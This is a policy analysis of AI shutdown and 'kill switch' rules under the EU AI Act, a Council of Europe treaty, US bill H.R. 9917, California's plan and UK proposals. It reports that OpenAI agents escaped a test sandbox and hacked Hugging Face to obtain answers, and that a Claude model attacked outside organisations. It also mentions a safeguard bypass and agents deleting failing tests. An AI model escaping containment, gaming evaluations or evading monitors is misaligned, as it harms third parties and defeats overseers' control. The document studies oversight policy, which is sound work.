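*Harmonised standards* are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to one in its Official Journal, a provider's product is presumed to comply if the provider follows the standard. In practice, a time limit or a definition of a safe state would have to appear in a standard on human oversight. The standards had not yet been published in July 2026, so the EU had no agreed way to test whether a stop button met its requirement.

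A non-European country that wants to rely on an EU declaration has even less basis for doing so. The Act lets the EU authorise foreign assessment bodies by agreement, but it does not require countries to accept each other's certificates, as the 1958 Agreement does. Most Annex III systems would not have a certificate from an outside body in any case.

### What binds general-purpose models

*General-purpose AI models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Article 14 does not apply to the models themselves, so a company that builds hiring software on Claude has to provide the stop button itself.

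Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce *systemic risks*, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission counts loss of control among these risks, as Fortune (2026) reported. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

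A developer that signs the code therefore has to consider whether people could fail to shut down its model. But neither Article 55 nor the code specifically requires the developer to build a shutdown mechanism, make it work within a given time or demonstrate it to an inspector. The developer could satisfy both with other safeguards, such as training the model to behave well and monitoring its use.

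The Commission can intervene more directly. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Ignoring a request can bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may hold a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments, and the Commission can make those binding.

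A recall takes a model off the EU market but still does not shut it down. The developer could keep running it on its own servers in California, and so could anyone who had downloaded the weights. Market regulators do not normally need to go further, because a withdrawn product such as a toaster is harmless in a warehouse. An AI model can still be dangerous in its developer's laboratory because it can reach the internet from there, as one did at OpenAI.

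The European Commission's power to examine models may be more useful for testing a stop mechanism. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, covers how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate it. These experts could try to stop a running agent and measure how long it takes, though no rule requires them to.

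### The July 2026 break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) sets out what was known that month.

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could carry out cyber attacks. For the evaluation, researchers turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in the company's products and placed the models in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Apparently without being told to, they used a previously unknown software flaw to get onto the internet and then hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

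In a similar incident that summer, Anthropic's Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Turning off the filters was reasonable, because a test of dangerous abilities reveals little if the product's safeguards block them. But it meant that containment depended mostly on the sandbox. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the public could not answer in July, including how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and how much effort it took to regain control. A shutdown rule would need to require developers to record both.

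Developers may not have to report such figures to anyone. Arnold and Llerena say that American state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident, since three of the laws' four categories of reportable incident require actual harm and the fourth has several conditions that are hard to prove.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office. The code of practice gives its signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model does something nobody intended but causes no measurable harm.

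### Does the research exemption cover it?

Article 2 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The definition of "general-purpose AI model" in the European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

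OpenAI's best argument follows from this wording. It was testing its models, and it has said that the one chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts pre-market testing. The Next Web adds that the Article 55 duties apply only once a model is on the market. If that is right, a developer has no obligations to the AI Office for its most dangerous experiments until it puts the resulting model on the market.

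Other lawyers read the Act more broadly. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. Before the incident, Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, found four ways to read Article 2(1) as covering models that a company uses only internally, along with objections based on the research exclusions. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its articles but are not binding, supports the broader reading. It says that a developer's own model should be exempt when used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

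At least three facts could matter, including what the developer was using the model for. A company that has an unreleased model write its production code every day is no longer just testing it, so the exclusion for testing fits that use badly. Evaluating the model's hacking skills looks much more like testing.

The second question is which model did what. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, Article 2(8) gives OpenAI little help with that model, because the exclusion covers only testing before release. But according to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, the internal model had "the broadest confirmed role".

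The third is where the test took place. Article 2(8) does not protect testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents did end up in the real world, but OpenAI had planned to keep the test contained. A court could still decide that a test stops being a laboratory test when it reaches somebody else's servers, though on the present wording that seems the harder argument to win.

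The Commission may have a way around the problem. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The violation would then be poor risk management by OpenAI and Anthropic, with the break-ins as evidence. This argument depends on the developers having had a duty to manage risk before release, which the lawyers dispute.

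### From questions to investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

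The Commission's requests cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. This question is about containment, so a developer could answer it well and still be slow to stop an agent that got out.

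On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or delay until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc's report of 6 December). No formal proceedings had opened by then, so nobody has yet had to defend either reading of the exemption.

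Drafters of an international agreement should avoid this dispute, whatever the Commission decides. A duty that begins when a product goes on sale suits cars, because an unsold prototype on a test track endangers few people. But AI developers test their most capable models before release, sometimes with the safeguards off, so a shutdown duty is most useful at the stage the EU excludes. The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act also excludes testing. A better trigger would be the first time a system can run code or send messages, even inside a sandbox.

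### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which Euronews called the first binding international AI treaty. Countries outside Europe can also sign it, and the signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States.

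The convention does not require countries to ensure that people can override, deactivate or shut down an AI system. The nearest provision is Article 8, under which each party must have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. A country could meet this with a stop button, but it could instead rely on audits or a complaints office.

Article 16 requires governments to have measures for identifying and reducing risks, and to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. But a government that assesses the need for a ban and decides against one has still complied.

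The convention also has wide exceptions. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must address the risks, but can do so either by applying the convention's duties or by taking "other appropriate measures". A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. The AI Act also excludes military and national-security uses, so neither text would require an off switch for an agent that a government runs for its intelligence service.

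The Council of Europe treaty relies mainly on reports for enforcement. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have at least one domestic body to oversee compliance. Governments settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they agree on. The treaty provides no inspectors, laboratories, shared tests or certificates, so a government that doubted another's oversight could ask questions at a meeting but could not demand a demonstration.

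Signing does not bind a country to these duties. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. It opened for signature in September 2024, and a year later it still lacked enough ratifications.

On testing, though, the convention has better wording than the AI Act. Like the Act, it excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, but the exclusion ends if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Coverage during testing therefore depends on what a test might do to outsiders, not on whether the product is on sale. A hacking evaluation that could spill onto the internet and expose people's private data would arguably be covered from the start. An AI agreement could combine this exception with the AI Act's stop clause and add the time limit and test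 that both texts lack.

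## The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act and California's plan

California came close to enacting a shutdown duty in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers, before training the most expensive AI models, to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". Early drafts extended this duty to all copies and derivative models. Developers who publish their model weights objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers, and feared that the law would hold them responsible. The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training and the operation of any model or derivative "controlled by a developer". Developers could meet that duty, but it left out downloaded copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He revived parts of it after the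 rogue AI incidents of 2026, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced H.R. 9917 in Congress on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The paragraph numbers below refer to a draft dated 13 July that Lieu's office posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill tracker's summary of H.R. 9917, gives the same main thresholds, deadlines and penalties as the draft.

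### Which companies and systems count

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the detailed rules through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Until it changes the definitions, a company has duties only if it meets three conditions (g)(4):

- It operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
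- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices (g)(6). The company does not have to be the developer, so a cloud provider that sells access to somebody else's model could qualify. This is sensible because the provider controls the copies on its own servers.

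Few companies would reach the revenue threshold, as a lawyer interviewed by TechTarget pointed out, so the bill would not apply to a shop with a chatbot. But both thresholds have odd effects. Suppose a developer needs 40 million hours of chip time to train a model. At $3 an hour, training costs $120 million, and the bill covers the model. If the price falls to $2, training an identical model costs $80 million, and the bill does not cover it.

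The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue. If each model counts as a separate system, every new one would be exempt at first, when people know least about how it behaves. DHS could avoid this by treating successive versions as one system when it updates the definitions, which it must do within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

### Four abilities, but no test of them

Under rules due within the same 90 days, each covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things (b)(1)(A):

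- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or DHS has identified as a risk;
- shut down the system.

Three of these are fairly clear. The bill doesn't define the fourth, which must mean more than stopping inference because the drafters listed it separately. It might include ending a training run, or stopping software that an agent has left running elsewhere. The bill also doesn't specify a time limit, a safe state, or who may restart the system afterwards.

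A separate list, (b)(2), contains less drastic measures, including slowing the system down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The last of these comes closest to a safe state, because a hospital that relied on the system could keep working. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes the ability to throttle a system as a requirement, but under the draft DHS only has to consider requiring it.

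DHS would also publish standards for shutting systems down, but these would be voluntary and not due until 180 days after enactment (b)(3). Companies would therefore have to comply with the first rules for about three months without official guidance on how a good shutdown works. The draft also does not require a company to demonstrate its switch, or even to declare that it has one. By comparison, carmakers in the United States self-certify their brakes against a published standard. DHS could perhaps fill the gap by deciding that a company "maintains" an ability only if it regularly tests that ability, though a company could challenge this in court.

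The weakest part of the draft is a short paragraph on compliance, which says that a violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it (e). This is reasonable for a late form or a broken reporting page. Read literally, though, it also covers a kill switch that fails in an emergency because of a software bug, so the company could take four weeks to fix the switch without owing a penalty.

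### From an incident to an order

DHS may order a company to act only after a *covered incident*. The draft lists four kinds (g)(5):

- somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
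- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The company reports the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. DHS consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
3. It orders action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
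4. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model weights and the records of what the system did, warns users where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
5. DHS verifies this through an audit, the system's data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
6. The company may petition DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. DHS has five days to decide, and if it does not answer, the petition fails.
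7. The company may also take the order to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Step 5 improves on the European texts, because neither the AI Act's stop clause nor the Council of Europe convention requires anyone to check that a system has stopped. A treaty could use the same sequence of order, confirmation and inspection, perhaps with foreign inspectors present. Keeping the weights is also wise, because investigators need them to find out what went wrong, though it makes any shutdown under this bill reversible.

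But the duty to verify begins only when the company confirms that it has obeyed, so an inspector may not examine the switch until after an emergency in which it was supposed to work. If the company never confirms, DHS has to rely on its general powers to investigate and issue subpoenas.

The report can also come too late. If DHS relies on the company to learn of an incident, a dangerous system could run for 15 days before the government knew it had grounds for an order, and a copy can spread widely in that time. DHS can also learn of an incident from other sources, as the public did when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

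Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and breaching the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day (d)(2). The higher fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more than that from a system would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines for refusing. DHS can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a judge's order would be harder to ignore than a fine.

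### Incidents the bill would miss

The bill might not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the break-in began during a test of an unreleased model. *Red-teaming* means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

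The sponsors could argue that the incident wasn't red-teaming, because their draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" (g)(8), and nobody was controlling the environment once the agents were on Hugging Face's servers. A court could accept that. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that its evaluation was structured from start to finish, even though it went wrong. The Council of Europe convention's exclusion leaves less room for OpenAI's argument because it depends on what a test might do to outsiders.

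The bill seems to exclude two other groups of systems. The first is models that developers use only internally, because they are not offered to third parties, however capable they are. The second is models whose weights anyone can download, because posting weights is not obviously providing a hosted service or "other similar mechanism". The dispute over SB 1047 probably explains some of this caution about open weights. DHS could revisit how the bill treats open weights, since it has to consider how developers make weights available when it updates the definitions (a)(2). It is less clear that an agency may use an update to drop a condition that Congress wrote into the law.

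Another gap is misuse by people. As drafted, the emergency power is aimed at systems that disobey their developers, so a system that helps a criminal by following instructions may not trigger it. The sponsors' press release presents the bill as a response to both the suspension of two Claude models in June and the July break-in. But the June dispute began with a report that researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards. Bypassing safeguards is not on the list of covered incidents, unless someone can argue that the model itself was pursuing an unintended goal.

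DHS also cannot use the power until it determines that an incident "has occurred". The list of incidents includes concealment and loss of control, which can come before any injury, so DHS could sometimes act before anyone is hurt. But an official with strong evidence that a model was about to attack a power grid could not clearly order a stop.

### California's plan

Newsom's 18 September executive order, N-9-26, gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models (Mills, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, 2026). The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not impose one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Five days later the governor named four outside advisers, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian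 Hadfield, who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions another idea then under discussion, placing independent verifiers inside AI companies.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. They include letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and capping *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost, adds that the shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. The table compares the plan with the federal bill.

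| | H.R. 9917, in the July draft | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders a shutdown | DHS, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | State officials |
| When | After a covered incident | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act |
| Proof beforehand | None required | Developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut models down |
| Outside checks | Government verification after an order | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
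| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 48 hours for critical safety incidents |

California's plan is stronger where the federal draft is weakest. Developers would have to show that the switch works before anyone needs it, and independent testing would begin during a model's training. That could bring an internal evaluation like OpenAI's under outside scrutiny. Legislators still have to decide what counts as a demonstration, and whether stopping an idle system would be enough.

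California's plan would depend heavily on auditors. Two laws that Newsom signed this year already provide for a state register of AI auditors and a framework for *independent verification organisations*, which assess AI systems for safety. Under the new proposals, the state would license these organisations and could revoke a licence if one lost its independence or lacked expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation group METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep getting work. Vehicle approval has a similar weakness, since manufacturers choose the country where they apply. If state officials assigned the auditor, a foreign government would have more reason to trust the audit.

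The words "refuse to act" will need careful drafting. A company may agree to contain a system but do it slowly, or believe it has finished when a copy is still running. If officials can act only after a company refuses, they need a deadline after which delay counts as a refusal.

A state's power also has geographical limits. California can give orders to the people who run some of the world's largest AI companies because those companies are based there, but much of their computing power is in other states and countries. California cannot send an inspector into a data centre in Texas without help. Governments that signed an AI treaty would have the same difficulty with each other's data centres.

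### Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

In an October article on the legal site Lawfare, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticised the push for kill switches. They consider it dangerously unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 answers the first question fairly well and the other two badly.

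The power belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whom the president can dismiss at will. The secretary must consult two other officials but doesn't need their agreement. An administration could therefore threaten a company it disliked with an order to stop its main product. The power to suspend individual users raises a similar worry, because DHS may identify the users, and the grounds include a risk that somebody will break the company's terms of service. However, the draft allows orders only after a covered incident and requires them to be proportionate.

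Those limits depend on the definition of an incident, and the definition of loss of control is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that the program appears to work is pursuing a goal nobody intended, but this happens in ordinary use and is hardly a reason for a cabinet secretary to intervene. The draft sets no minimum level of harm for this category and no standard of proof. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a related criticism of both the California and federal proposals, that a law can authorise a shutdown without anyone knowing what evidence should trigger it.

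Review is quick but not very independent, because DHS decides petitions against its own orders. Even a company that petitions at the last moment will have an answer within a week of the order, with silence counting as a denial. The appeals court is independent, but the draft sets no deadline for its decision. US courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they consider it, and nothing in the draft prevents this, so a company with a strong case might get relief sooner. Much of the evidence would stay secret because information that companies submit is exempt from disclosure (f), although DHS must report its reasons to Congress.

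Lieu and Moran made their case in July, before the Lawfare article. Their best argument is that the government will stop AI systems whether or not a statute sets out how. In June, they said, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" because it had nothing better. A law with a list of incidents, a proportionality requirement and a route to court protects companies more than that, even if the list is imperfect. This seems right to me, but it is an argument for having a statute and doesn't address the gaps in this one.

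Supporters of the bill also make a commercial argument. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compared the bill to the brakes that let a car go fast, and predicted that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, companies have a reason to build the switch even without a law, but not to let the government use it. The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll question was about whether an off switch should exist, so the result is weak evidence of who voters would trust to use it.

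A company might also refuse to shut down its system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly enough. It considers a power cut most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. Even then, officials might not find the right building, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court, and cutting grid power is a weak backstop at best. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This criticism applies to H.R. 9917, because every action it authorises depends on the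 company's own staff to carry it out.

Deciding who can order a shutdown would be even harder under an international agreement, because the official who gives the order may answer to voters in one country while the system's users live in dozens of others. One compromise would let a national authority order an immediate stop on limited evidence, but have the order lapse after a week unless a court or an independent panel confirmed it. Officials could then act quickly, and companies and foreign governments would know within a week whether the order would stand.

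### Where the proposals stand

None of this is law. In late November H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. PRIA lists twelve cosponsors, ten Democrats and two Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse and have to be reintroduced. That leaves very little time for both chambers and the president to approve it. Its prospects may improve in the next Congress, because Democrats will control the House from January and elected Lieu as their caucus chair on 18 November.

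California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)), and says he wants "real shutdown authority" in law.

Congress could still restrict what California does. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas that include third-party audits and incident reporting. That could block California's 48-hour deadline and its use of licensed auditors. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would instead keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do. Lieu has also said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Treaty drafters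 would likewise have to decide whether a country may set stricter requirements than the agreed ones, such as a faster shutdown for imported systems.

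## One country's order, every country's users: the June 2026 suspension of two Claude models

In June 2026 one government issued an export order, and customers in every country lost access to two Claude models. The sponsors of H.R. 9917 later called the order awkward.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter telling it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic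 to disable new frontier models* (2026).

The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore suspended both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this a global kill switch in practice and noted that both models were gone within hours. Developers can evidently meet a short deadline for cutting off access, but neither the EU's AI Act nor H.R. 9917 sets one.

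### An export with nothing shipped

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public consultation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a statute allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Commerce applied the licence requirement to all foreigners, regardless of their country or any link to military intelligence, and the law firm found no precedent for applying it so broadly.

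It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce's export office advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

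The government could respond in two ways. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's output could be controlled technology if it helps somebody build a cyber weapon. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers an argument based on *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay finds this argument weak because the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable version as an export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

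Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little time to resolve the dispute.

Drafters of a shutdown clause should avoid relying on export controls, even if the courts would have upheld the order. Export controls restrict who can receive something, so the order depended on nationality, which has little to do with whether a system is safe to run. A shutdown clause should identify the system and the operations that must stop.

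### The model kept running

Anthropic cut off its customers but kept the weights, and it almost certainly continued to run the model internally. During the suspension it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and found that it blocked the reported way around Fable's safeguards in more than 99 per cent of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the old and new safeguards. The order allowed American employees to work on the model but barred their foreign colleagues, some of whom, Rozenshtein warned, might have been needed to fix the problem.

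The June suspension therefore withdrew access to the models but did not shut them down. Withdrawing access is a reasonable response to misuse, because criminals cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. It would not have helped a month later against the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face break-in, because those agents were not serving customers whose access could be withdrawn.

### Whether the danger was real

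The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the result enabled a cyber weapon.

Anthropic said the finding was minor. It reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration code. If so, the order did very little to restrict access to these capabilities, and no order to American companies could have withdrawn the Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but an outside laboratory could check its claim quickly. An emergency procedure could require such a check within days of the order.

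### Notice and appeal

Anthropic said the letter gave it no details of the security concern. Sacks, however, said the administration had first asked the company to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. If he is right, Anthropic had some warning, though it is unclear how much.

On 18 June four members of the House, including Ted Lieu, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the company had been given a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade the department to restore access, who would decide, and whether the department had followed the interagency process in the statute it cited. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export office, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P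 Global, 2026).

Anthropic could negotiate with the department, apply for a licence or sue, but a hospital in Manila that had started using Fable had no obvious way to do any of these. An American customer could at least try the courts, as Legion did, but Legion's standing depended on being an affected business in the United States, with lawyers who knew the system.

### How access came back

The suspension ended in stages.

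| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Suspended for all customers | Suspended for all customers |
| 26 June | Still suspended | Listed organisations and their foreign employees no longer need a licence |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Access returns worldwide | Anthropic announces that access is restored |

American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure regained Mythos first. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about other partners, including foreign ones, even though the licence requirement had ended. So lifting the order did not by itself give foreign defenders the same access as American ones.

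According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the loss of the models had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. It is hard to tell how much harm this did. Few customers can have come to depend on Fable, which had been on sale for only three days, and they could fall back on older Claude models. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

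Foreign users were also affected by the terms of Anthropic's settlement with the US government. The new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one. Anthropic promised American officials expanded early access to some future models and quick reports of serious attempts to bypass its safeguards. These measures may be good, but British and Japanese regulators had no say in them.

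### Why Britain refused a switch of its own

Some British legislators wanted their government to have a shutdown power too. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had worked with the campaign group ControlAI to propose an amendment to a cyber security bill. According to Sobel in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, regulations could give a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that they use or deploy, in "an AI security or operational emergency". In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, made a similar proposal in the House of Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that he called it a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure.

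The UK government rejected the proposed AI "kill switch" on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). A spokesperson argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC's report, adds that the government's opposition makes the proposal unlikely to become law but does not stop Parliament from considering it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a British switch would offer little protection against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

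This argument is strong for models that run abroad. If Britain had blocked Fable in June and the United States had not, an attacker in another country could have kept using it against British targets. But the amendment also covered AI systems in British data centres, where a British order would stop the system itself, and the government's published reason does not really address that case. A limited power can still be useful, since a country with no way to stop an agent on its own soil has to hope that the operator will cooperate.

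Sobel had already accepted part of the objection, calling the power necessary but "not without its limits" in an article for PoliticsHome. He said there that superintelligent AI was the deeper problem. On 8 September, three days before the refusal, he presented a separate bill against developing it, intended as a first step towards international rules. The government would not support that bill either, though it was exploring narrower measures, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

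Using the proposed power to close a data centre near London could also cut off customers in Dublin or Nairobi, whose governments would have no part in the decision. Sobel's text at least lets a minister shut down only the AI system instead, and regulations could require the minister to try that first.

British ministers now say the answer has to be international. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A week later, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds thought a national AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models. That risk is real because Britain buys its most advanced AI from abroad. But Britain lost two of those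 models in June without passing any law, so avoiding legislation doesn't secure its access.

### What an agreement could add

A country where a model causes harm may have no power over the servers it runs on. An AI agreement could adapt the 1958 vehicle agreement's procedure for faulty products. Any party with evidence of serious harm could then ask the *host state*, the country where the model runs, to stop it. The host would still decide, because few governments would let a foreign official switch off a data centre on their territory. But the agreement could require the host to answer within, say, six hours and to give reasons if it refused. If the model ran in several countries, the request would have to go to all of them.

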